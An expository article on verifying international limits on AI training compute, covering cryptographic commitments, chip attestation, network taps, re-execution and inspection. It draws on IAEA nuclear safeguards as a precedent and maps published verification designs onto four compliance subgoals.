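# Layered verification of AI agreements: combining cryptography, chip attestation and inspection

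## What has to be verified, and the terms needed

In arms control, verification means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised. Inspectors have long counted missiles and measured uranium, and since about 2023 a small research field has tried to extend the practice to artificial intelligence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For AI, this includes the size of a training run or the safety tests a developer carried out, and the checks must not expose the system or its owner's secrets.

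A training-run limit is one of the simplest promises to write down. It caps the total arithmetic that anyone may use to train one model. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, allows for a threshold in total FLOP, which suits a rule about models, or in FLOP per second, which suits a rule about facilities. Article IV of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans any training run above a "Strict Threshold" and leaves runs below a lower "Monitored Threshold" free of oversight. Governments are some way from signing anything like it. The new dialogue between the United States and China covers testing practices and alerts about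 serious incidents, going by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Why a limit between rivals needs checking

A state that limits its own AI training may lose ground to a rival that does not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Both sides can gain if both hold back, but each would do better still by holding back in public and advancing in secret.

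Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause. In the model, they can cooperate as long as neither has to spend more on monitoring that deters cheating than the pause is worth to it. Monitoring also has to work quickly. Computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to reach the frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the response window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained once the window falls below 6.89 months. These figures rest on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact times. Speed also matters because, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, once a forbidden run has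 produced a model, its owner can copy it without anyone noticing.

Researchers call the party whose computing is being checked the *Prover* and the party checking it the *Verifier*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In an international agreement, the Prover is a state together with its companies, and the Verifier is another state or an international body. The Prover reports its sites and what it ran on them. The compute it reports is *declared*, and any it leaves out is *undeclared*. Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four subgoals, which amount to checking whether the Prover's declarations are true, whether the declared uses are permitted, and whether known or hidden sites have been used for anything else.

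### Why the Prover cannot simply hand over the evidence

Computing power is easier to check than most inputs to an AI system. Large training runs need large buildings full of specialised chips, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, such hardware can be detected and counted in a way that data and algorithms cannot. But the presence of chips reveals little about how they are used. Shavit observes that a harmful model and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. A limit on the computing used to train any one model is harder still to verify, because a site can do any amount of computing for its customers without breaking the limit.

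A Verifier with the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), training data and code could work out how much computing the run took. But it would also have the model itself, because anyone who copies the weights file gets the product of the whole run without paying for it. That would defeat the purpose of a limit between rivals.

Older agreements faced a milder form of the same problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's arming to assure its rival of compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The severity of the problem depends on what a state has to disclose. Baker and colleagues regard a list of data centres as much less sensitive than a record of what ran in them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told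 each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The draft treaty's Article IV would have a party give an international technical body checkpoints of a model (saved copies of its weights) on request, including the final one. Both rivals would have to trust that body with their most valuable files. Most of the technical literature assumes that no such body exists and looks for ways to check secret information without seeing it.

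### The basic tools

The first of these ways is the *commitment*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that gives that string. A Prover can therefore give the Verifier the string and keep the file private, but can't change the file later without being noticed. For example, if a developer gives the Verifier the hash of a model's weights on 1 March, it can't claim in June that the weights on that date were different. A commitment doesn't show that a record is true, because a Prover can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one.

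A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a power meter signs its hourly readings and the Prover alters one on its way to the Verifier, the signature will no longer match.

An *attestation* is a report of which hardware and software are running, signed with a secret key inside a chip. A Verifier could use one to confirm that an accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic) runs the agreed version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The Verifier must assume that the key is in that chip and that nobody has extracted it. A *root of trust* is a key, component or party that has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can check it. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the check to hold, and it is usually much larger than the root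 of trust.

Some processors also contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. Chip makers sell this feature as Confidential Computing. It would let a Verifier run a secret set of test questions on a Prover's secret model and reveal only the score. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried such confidential evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Anthropic had no reason to attack its own pilot, and according to the UN brief, the protection probably does not hold against all state-level capabilities.

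A *network tap* is a device that copies the traffic on a data link. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the Verifier receives a running series of hashes. The Verifier could later challenge the Prover to produce the traffic behind any hash. The plaintext would go to a secure facility for checking, never to the Verifier directly. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one false record, however much traffic there was in total.

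A Verifier often checks a challenged record by *re-execution*, which means repeating a sample of a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. For example, the Verifier might take two checkpoints that a developer saved an hour apart, rerun the training steps between them in a secure facility, and compare the outcome with the second checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so designers use samples. Shavit adds that training is not perfectly reproducible in practice, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a dishonest Prover can try to exploit.

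### What each side has to fear

In a domestic setting, a regulator checks a company, and the courts and police back the regulator. Between states, the Prover controls the building, its power supply and the staff, and can direct its intelligence services to help with concealment. Shavit notes that it could also compel several companies to each contribute a small share of their chips to one hidden run, so that an audit of any single firm would find little. The Prover's most important advantage is physical possession of the chips. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He proposes physically inspecting a random sample of chips, because most such attacks cause damage that is very hard to hide.

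The Verifier is also a threat. It is probably a rival with its own intelligence services, and an agreement would give it devices or inspectors inside the Prover's most sensitive buildings. Cankaya and colleagues therefore require that the Prover cannot hide significant amounts of information from their device and that the Verifier cannot extract secrets through it. In their design, an optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the device transmits, so the Prover can check for itself that only correct hashes leave the site. Baker and colleagues suggest similarly restricting the output of tests, perhaps to a pass or fail, which leaves little room for stolen information.

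Shavit makes verification more feasible by assuming that the Prover is a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) and thought it described much of business, political and diplomatic life. The malicious adversary of standard theory, by contrast, deviates in any way that helps it and does not care who notices. Security against a malicious adversary requires making cheating impossible, but security against a covert one only requires that every attempt have a known minimum chance of detection, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

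The weaker goal, detecting cheating often enough to deter it, is far easier to achieve. In one protocol, a party sends several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check that they are honest. With a matching safeguard on the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor (the chance of catching a cheat) of one half, and ten give about nine tenths. Inspection of data centres works similarly. A covert Prover has to conceal its run at every check for as long as the run lasts. If each of 60 daily checks had only a 5% chance of exposing it, and the checks were independent, the chance of exposure would be about 95%. Sampling can only document what a party indifferent to discovery does, and physical barriers would be needed to stop it.

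Whether a given chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what the Prover stands to gain and lose. Deterrence could also fail if a state expected its secret run to bring a decisive lead before anyone could respond, because it would then have little reason to fear discovery. The shrinking response window that Gan describes makes this more likely.

### A worked example: one site of 100,000 accelerators

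An illustrative data centre makes the quantities concrete. Suppose that it holds 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure that Shavit uses for an NVIDIA H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Real workloads never keep chips at their peak, so suppose also an average utilisation of 35%, which is an assumption and not a measurement. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the site does

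100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

Suppose the agreement caps any training run at 10^26 FLOP. If the whole site worked on one model, it would reach the cap in about 33 days. A smaller share of the site would take proportionally longer.

| Share of the site used for one run | Accelerators | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 33 |
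| Half | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 66 |
| A tenth | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 330 |
| A hundredth | 1,000 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 3,300 |

Over a year the site does about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times the cap, and all of it may be lawful. A violation could therefore take as little as 9% of the year's work. *Compute accounting*, which compares the computing a facility declared with the computing its hardware must have done, would have to be quite precise to rule this out. If 5% of the site's work stayed unexplained, that would be enough for one forbidden run about every 22 months. These figures assume the site runs at 35% of its peak speed. At full peak speed, it would reach the cap in under 12 days.

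A checkpoint from before the cap does not prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore claims only that the sampling scheme will catch runs that reach twice the threshold, which the full site would do on day 66. A Verifier that wants to catch the run before it breaks the limit has to set a lower threshold, such as half the cap, which the site would pass after about 17 days.

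### Why the checks come in layers

No tool in this list covers all the activity at such a site. Re-execution tests only the runs that the Prover declared, and an attestation covers only the chip that signed it. A tap at the edge of the site records what enters and leaves but not the computation inside. A power meter measures the building's total energy use but not which model used the energy, and inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about. Published designs therefore combine many *mechanisms*, single methods or devices that help check one part of an agreement, and group them into *layers*, sets of similar mechanisms that rest on the same assumptions. Baker and colleagues describe six layers that they consider largely independent, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and they think that each, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Most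 of the technical layers still need substantial research. The benefit of combining layers also depends on their independence, because a *common-mode failure*, one cause that defeats several layers at once, would leave the Verifier with much less assurance than the number of layers suggests.

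## How nuclear safeguards combine accounting, seals and inspection

The best-established example of layered verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *safeguards*, its checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA (1983) dates its first inspection to 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. By 2024 it was applying safeguards in about 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

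The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The terms come from a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. Its objective, as quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. (NPEC, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, is an American research group that considers the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, too lax.) The state keeps the accounts of its own material, and the IAEA checks them with independent measurements. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats this accounting as the fundamental measure, complemented by seals and cameras.

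### Closing the books

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into *material balance areas*, zones for which it can measure what comes in, what goes out and what is there. It keeps a ledger for each zone, adding receipts and subtracting shipments. About once a year it also measures the stock that is physically present, and the state reports the results to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count the items and measure a random sample with their own instruments. The gap between the ledger and the physical stock is the *material unaccounted for*:

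material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plutonium plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg, its ledger should show 110 kg at the end. If the plant finds only 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Plutonium can be missing from a plant's accounts even if no one stole it. In a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, much of it is liquid or powder, some sticks to the equipment, and every instrument has some error. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero difference between the recorded and measured amounts wherever a plant handles material in bulk. In a zone that holds only separate items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and anything else needs investigating.

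Large gaps in nuclear accounts can have mundane causes. In 1994, Japanese officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium missing from the books at Tokai had gathered as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the enclosed cabinets in which workers handle it, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the campaign group newsletter Nuclear Monitor. Nine years later, the Japanese government announced that Tokai's reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, had extracted 59 kg less since 1977 than projected, revising its earlier figure of 206 kg. The science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The explanations may well be right, but they came from the party under inspection, and inspectors could not have confirmed them from the ledger alone.

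### How much, how soon and how surely

To judge how large a loss matters, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. The dust at Tokai came to almost nine significant quantities.

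The agency also estimates a *conversion time* for each material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon if the state had already built the factories and tested everything else. NPEC (2025) lists these times beside the agency's timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
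|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh fuel containing plutonium | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |

In the first two rows, a state could finish the parts three weeks before the agency's deadline for detecting the diversion. NPEC concludes that timely detection of diverted metal is not possible. The conversion times assume that the state has prepared everything in advance, so they are close to a worst case, but a state planning a diversion has good reason to prepare.

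A sample can miss the one container that matters, so the agency also chooses how likely it wants to be to find a fault. The common levels in the glossary are 20%, 50% and 90%. To reach a given level, inspectors calculate the number of items to check, *n*, from

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Consider a store of 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty at least eight cans, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of choosing one of them must check 251. For a 50% chance they need 83, and for a 20% chance only 28. If the thief took a tenth of the contents from each of 80 cans instead, 29 checks would give a 90% chance of choosing one, but the instrument would have to notice that a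 can was 10% short. The actual chance of detection is therefore lower than the chosen level whenever the instruments are less than perfect.

How much uncertainty to accept is as much a political choice as a technical one. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

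### What the ledger misses

Accounting also has to separate a real loss from measurement error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance, which would be a standard deviation of 4 kg on the 400 kg that the plant received in the 6 kg example. Even with nothing missing, the measured gap would exceed 6.6 kg (1.645 standard deviations) one time in twenty. An inspector who tolerates 5% false alarms would therefore set the alarm at 6.6 kg, and the 6 kg gap would not trigger it.

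A real loss shifts the whole range of likely results upward. For 95% of that range to lie above the alarm, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 4 kg = 3.29 × 4 kg ≈ 13.2 kg.

A loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity, would set off the alarm about 64% of the time. At the agency's usual false alarm rate of about 1%, the alarm threshold would rise to 9.3 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would drop to about 37%.

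Losses are harder to detect at larger plants because the measurement error grows with the amount they handle. With a 1% error, a plant that processed 8,000 kg between balances would have a standard deviation of 80 kg, and it could lose 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the loss could be detected to the same 95% standard. According to NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that technical and political obstacles kept the agency from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants.

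Balancing the accounts more often helps because less material passes through between balances, so some plants give the agency detailed figures almost in real time. But a thief can also take a little in each period. Repeated measurements average out random errors, but they don't correct for a scale that always reads slightly low.

### Seals and cameras

The IAEA's second layer is *containment and surveillance*. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that keep material in place, usually with seals on the openings. Surveillance means cameras and other recording devices, or inspectors watching in person. Together they preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that the material inspectors have measured has not changed since. For example, operators at many power reactors open the core only about every 18 months, so inspectors seal it, leave its fuel out of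 the yearly check, and verify the fuel at the next opening.

Seals reduce the weakness of the accounts in two ways. If a can stays sealed between two inventories, both record it at the same measured value, so its measurement error cancels out and only the material the plant processed adds to the uncertainty. More importantly, a seal works the same way however much material is taken. Accounts with a standard deviation of 4 kg can miss an 8 kg loss, but anyone stealing from a sealed store has to get past the seal, whether they take 8 kg or 80 grams. If a camera at the exit had an 80% chance of recording the removal, and its failures were unrelated to errors in the accounts, the two together would miss an 8 kg loss about 7% of the time, compared with 36% for the accounts alone. A common-mode failure, such as a bribed guard, would undo most of that gain.

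Inspectors have to examine the seal, its attachment and the container, since a thief might cut through the back of a box without touching the seal. Some seals are single-use and carry unique markings. Others contain electronics that log every opening and protect the log cryptographically.

Seals also break by accident, and the state must then tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. A broken seal doesn't show that anything is missing, so the agency measures the material again to find out. How much it has to measure depends on what the seal enclosed. If the 1,000 cans were in ten sealed rooms of 100 and one seal failed, inspectors would need to check only 26 cans in that room for the same 90% chance of finding the theft. Without separate rooms, they would need to check 251 again. If they can't measure at once, they can reseal the room until they can.

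Nuclear material is sometimes very hard to remeasure, for example after the operator has welded used fuel into a canister for long-term storage. In such cases the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that if one fails, nobody has to open the canister. Using two measures helps most when they work on different physical principles. A power cut could stop two cameras at once but wouldn't affect a metal seal, and a tool that defeats one kind of seal wouldn't disable a camera.

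### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The safeguards described so far all start from what the state declares. In June 1981, Israel bombed a nuclear research centre in Iraq. In 1983, the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations, and that the inspections planned for the centre's main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any diversion. That may have been true of the reactor, but Iraq went on to pursue a clandestine weapons programme that safeguards failed to detect. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

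The model agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice, inspectors on routine inspections could enter only agreed points in declared plants and read the associated records. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and obtain its agreement to visit additional places. Because its inspectors looked mainly at declared plants, the agency also had little evidence on which to base such a request.

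The discovery led the agency to start Programme 93+2 in 1993, as Listner, Canty and colleagues recount in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. The programme aimed to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and it led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that a state can sign. A state that signs reports more of its nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and gives inspectors access to more places. Baker describes the political bar to investigating a suspect site as much lower under the protocol. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with clean cloths to collect particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, whose composition can reveal what people handled there in the past. For each state, the agency now works out the technically plausible paths to one significant quantity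 and plans its checks around them.

Many of the leads about hidden sites still come from national intelligence agencies, which share them voluntarily. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although his count rests on a few known attempts at serious violations and can't include undiscovered ones. But inspectors can visit every declared plant on schedule and learn nothing about an undeclared one. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals while the illegal work went on.

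### What carries over to AI chips

Nuclear accounting methods carry over well to AI accelerators, which are separate items with serial numbers. A hall of accelerators resembles a store of fuel assemblies more than a plant full of powder, so the number unaccounted for should be zero. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 accelerators in the worked example were missing or fake. By the IAEA's formula, an inspector would need to check only 24 to have a 90% chance of noticing, provided the check could tell a real accelerator from a fake. Seals on the racks could preserve the result until the next visit. Baker estimates, with rough arithmetic, that direct inspection costs for chips in data centres would be lower than or similar to those states have accepted for nuclear safeguards. He adds that this requires methods, not yet developed, for checking the hardware without exposing its users' secrets.

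The nuclear standards for amount and time also have counterparts. In the worked example, 10,000 accelerators would need 330 days to reach the cap, so a Verifier that could respond within a year might treat 10,000 accelerators as its significant quantity. It would need to revise this figure often because, as War on the Rocks points out, better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing produces, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now. The time goals for plutonium would be too slow for the full site, which would reach the cap in 33 days.

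The balance equation has no equivalent for computing, because unused computing time disappears and leaves no closing stock to compare with the ledger. If someone removes plutonium in March, inspectors can still find the shortage in December, but a data centre used for a forbidden run in March has the same chips in December. Environmental sampling has no counterpart either, since a finished computation leaves no particles behind. The Verifier therefore has to observe the work as it happens or rely on records that the Prover committed to at the time. Compute accounting is one way to do this.

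A gap in the record is therefore much harder to repair for compute than for nuclear material. If a seal on a plutonium store fails, inspectors can still measure the material. If a power meter at the worked-example site fails for a week, nobody can measure that week's power use afterwards. The site could have done 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, about a fifth of the cap. The Prover could offer committed logs, but re-execution would show only that the logs describe real computations. Duplicate instruments would have to be standard, whereas the IAEA reserves them for material that is hard to remeasure.

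Nuclear safeguards also had the advantage of starting early. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA explained that nuclear material was unusually easy to detect and measure, and that in the early years it was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. Other countries had no existing stocks to find. AI chips are already sold around the world, so any agreement would have to begin by establishing where they are.

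The nuclear precedent for protecting secrets is more encouraging than it might appear. A state can ask the agency to draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the inside. At certain uranium enrichment plants, inspectors enter the sensitive halls at short notice under rules that protect the technology. This approach is harder to apply to a data centre, because a tap at its edge doesn't record the computing inside. An article in War on the Rocks warns that chip counts, network layouts and usage records could show a rival how quickly a state can mobilise its computing. The article considers it unproven that evidence of compliance can be separated from such secrets when the opponent is a state.

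The nuclear precedent is weakest for the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. China and the United States are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. Each of the five gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA's conclusions about these states for 2024 covered only material in the selected facilities. Neither China nor the United States has opened its whole nuclear industry to the agency the way Japan has. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model for mutual inspection. Each side declared its weapons and let the other's inspectors count them. Baker notes that the two sides began with intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range ones, where more was at stake.

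## Listing the ways to break a limit and choosing a check for each

A Verifier of AI limits can plan its checks much as the IAEA does for a state. The Verifier starts from the text of the rule, lists the ways the Prover could break it while appearing to comply, and chooses checks for each. The result is a *coverage table*, with a row for every claim that must be true if the Prover is complying. A row with no check, or only a weak one, shows where the regime would fail.

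Baker and colleagues propose four subgoals that can serve as the rows. They adapted an IAEA framework to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months.

### Four subgoals for one rule

The rule has to be precise before anyone can list the ways to break it. War on the Rocks describes one such rule, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on covered chips, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The worked example uses a simpler rule, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on any one run.

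If the Prover breaks the cap, it does the forbidden computing either on chips that the Verifier knows about or on chips that it doesn't. On known chips, the Prover either reports the computing or leaves it out. If the Prover reports it, the report is either false, or true and itself evidence of the violation. These four cases cover every possibility, so a Verifier that could exclude all of them would know that the Prover had complied. In practice, it can exclude each one only with some probability.

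A false report describes a job as smaller than it was or as a different kind of work. At the worked-example site, the Prover might report a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP as one of 8 × 10^25 and describe the other 7 × 10^25 as answering customers' questions. The Verifier could re-execute random samples of the reported customer work to see whether the declared model gives the declared answers. It could also check the report against signed records from the chips or recordings of network traffic. Baker and colleagues treat training, the running of finished models (*inference*) and work unrelated to AI separately. Some unrelated work is easy to verify. The output of cryptocurrency mining, for example, proves that someone did the computing. Other claims call for a plausibility check. For example, an AI company that reported spending $1 billion on weather simulations would need to explain why.

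A true report can also describe a violation that the Prover hopes nobody will notice. Under a cap, the Verifier can easily add up the arithmetic in each declared run once it trusts the reports, but deciding what counts as one run is harder. Five reported runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP are all legal if each trains a new model, but if each continues training the model from the run before, the final model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and broke the cap. The Prover could commit to the starting weights of every run, and for a new model it could show that those weights were random by regenerating them from a committed seed. The draft treaty also separately limits *post-training*, the further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*.

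Other rules make this subgoal much harder. If an agreement bans models with dangerous abilities, the Verifier needs tests that measure the danger, and it has to run them without learning the model's secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a FLOP limit or a maximum test score, may not fully capture the policy's purpose. Cankaya and colleagues' tap design deals with undeclared work in a known cluster and doesn't address whether the declared work obeys the rules.

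Even if every report is true and every declared run is legal, the site may have done work it didn't report. Chip logs, network taps and power sensors can each reveal this. If a site spends part of its time on unreported work, its declared jobs will seem unnecessarily slow, or its chips will use more power than those jobs need.

Finally, the Prover may have chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. They could be in a separate building or in a concealed part of a known site. IAEA inspectors visit plants during construction to confirm that they match their plans, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres to rule out hidden rooms, though separate buildings are a much harder problem.

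| Subgoal | False claim | Checks that answer it | What the checks need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | A declared job was smaller than it really was, or a different kind of work | Re-execution of samples, signed chip records, recorded network traffic | Records that the Prover committed to at the time |
| Permitted runs | The declared runs obey the rule | Adding up FLOP, tracing starting weights, confidential tests of the model | An agreed definition of one training run |
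| Known sites | The declared jobs are all that the site did | Compute accounting, complete chip logs, network taps | A count of the site's chips and their normal speed |
| Hidden chips | The Prover has no other chips | Chip tracking, satellite images, inspection of suspect sites | A count of all the chips ever made |

Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies can contribute to every row. Baker and colleagues think that these could be ready soonest, because they need no new hardware, but that nobody knows how well they would work.

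Existing domestic rules provide almost no checks for the ways a limit could be broken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European Union's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme. All three relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, and none included an independent technical way to confirm them.

### The weakest row

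A Prover that wants to escape detection will break the limit in the way the Verifier is least likely to catch. Suppose a regime would catch a false report 95% of the time, a forbidden run in an honest report 99% of the time, undeclared work at a known site 80% of the time, and hidden chips 20% of the time. The Prover would use hidden chips, so the regime would have about a 20% chance of detecting a violation. Better power sensors that raised the 80% to 95% would not change that 20%. If better chip tracking raised the rate for hidden chips to 50%, the regime's chance of detecting a violation would rise to 50%.

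The rule has two exceptions. A Prover may accept a greater risk of detection to save money, because a secret data centre costs far more than an unreported job on chips it already has. It may also spread a violation over several rows. For example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could be split evenly between a known site and a hidden one, and neither half would reach the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each subgoal, for example by half each time the goal divides in two. The worked example divides twice to give four rows, so the check in each row would have to detect 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the cap. The full site could perform that much computation in about eight days. Lower thresholds make the Verifier's job harder, because random sampling and approximate measurements are less reliable for distinguishing a small violation from ordinary error.

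Within a row, a satellite and a whistleblower can make up for each other's failures, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do, but two satellites looking for the same cooling equipment can't. Baker and colleagues evaluated more than 20 mechanisms for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. They treat satellite images, financial audits and several others as supplements because a determined state could get around them. These checks can still make evasion riskier. For example, a Prover that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, and an employee there could reveal it.

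### How published designs fill the rows

Shavit's 2023 scheme covers training runs. Chips keep records, the Verifier re-executes samples of the declared training, and supply-chain tracking accounts for chips elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) argues that states are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Its methods include inspections, a chip registry, satellites and financial records. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists up to a hundred measures. A 2026 *Summary* of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, acknowledges that evaluating what advanced models can do is still difficult. It adds that evaluation methods might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development.

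These three works, all published by 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Baker and colleagues covered much of the same material a year later and arranged the mechanisms by subgoal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One of its schemes needs simple verification devices in ordinary data centres and one special data centre that both sides have verified, where confidential checks could run.

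The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) examines what governments could add quickly to existing data centres. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn shared safety commitments into claims that each can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

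| Design | Rule checked | Subgoals covered | Main evidence | Whom it trusts | When deployable | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Limits on large training runs | All four | Chip records, re-executed samples | Chips, after physical inspection of a sample | After further research | Training is not exactly reproducible |
| Wasil and colleagues | Limits on advanced AI | Known sites, hidden chips | Inspections, chip registry, satellites | Inspectors, whistleblowers | Mostly existing tools | No re-execution of declared runs |
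| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Many possible rules | All four | Up to 100 measures | Depends on the measure | Varies | Testing what models can do |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code | All four | Six layers | Depends on the layer | Staff-based layers first | States could probably evade the technical layers without more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Mainly rules on AI in data centres | All four | Added devices, shared data centre | A data centre that both sides verify | A few years, with serious effort | AI in mobile devices, such as weapons |
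| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | All four | Chips gathered at monitored sites | An international technical body | Inspectors first | Small hidden sites |
| Cankaya | Approved models, banned uses and similar rules | All except hidden chips | Hashed network traffic, re-execution | Each side trusts its own processors | Weeks or months, as a target | Secure installation, telling faults from cheating |
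| Shih and colleagues | Shared safety commitments | Depends on the claim | Oversight, proofs, infrastructure | Jointly trusted research | Varies | Arrangements that both sides accept |

The gaps listed for Wasil and colleagues and for the draft treaty come from Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The others are limits the designers themselves acknowledge.

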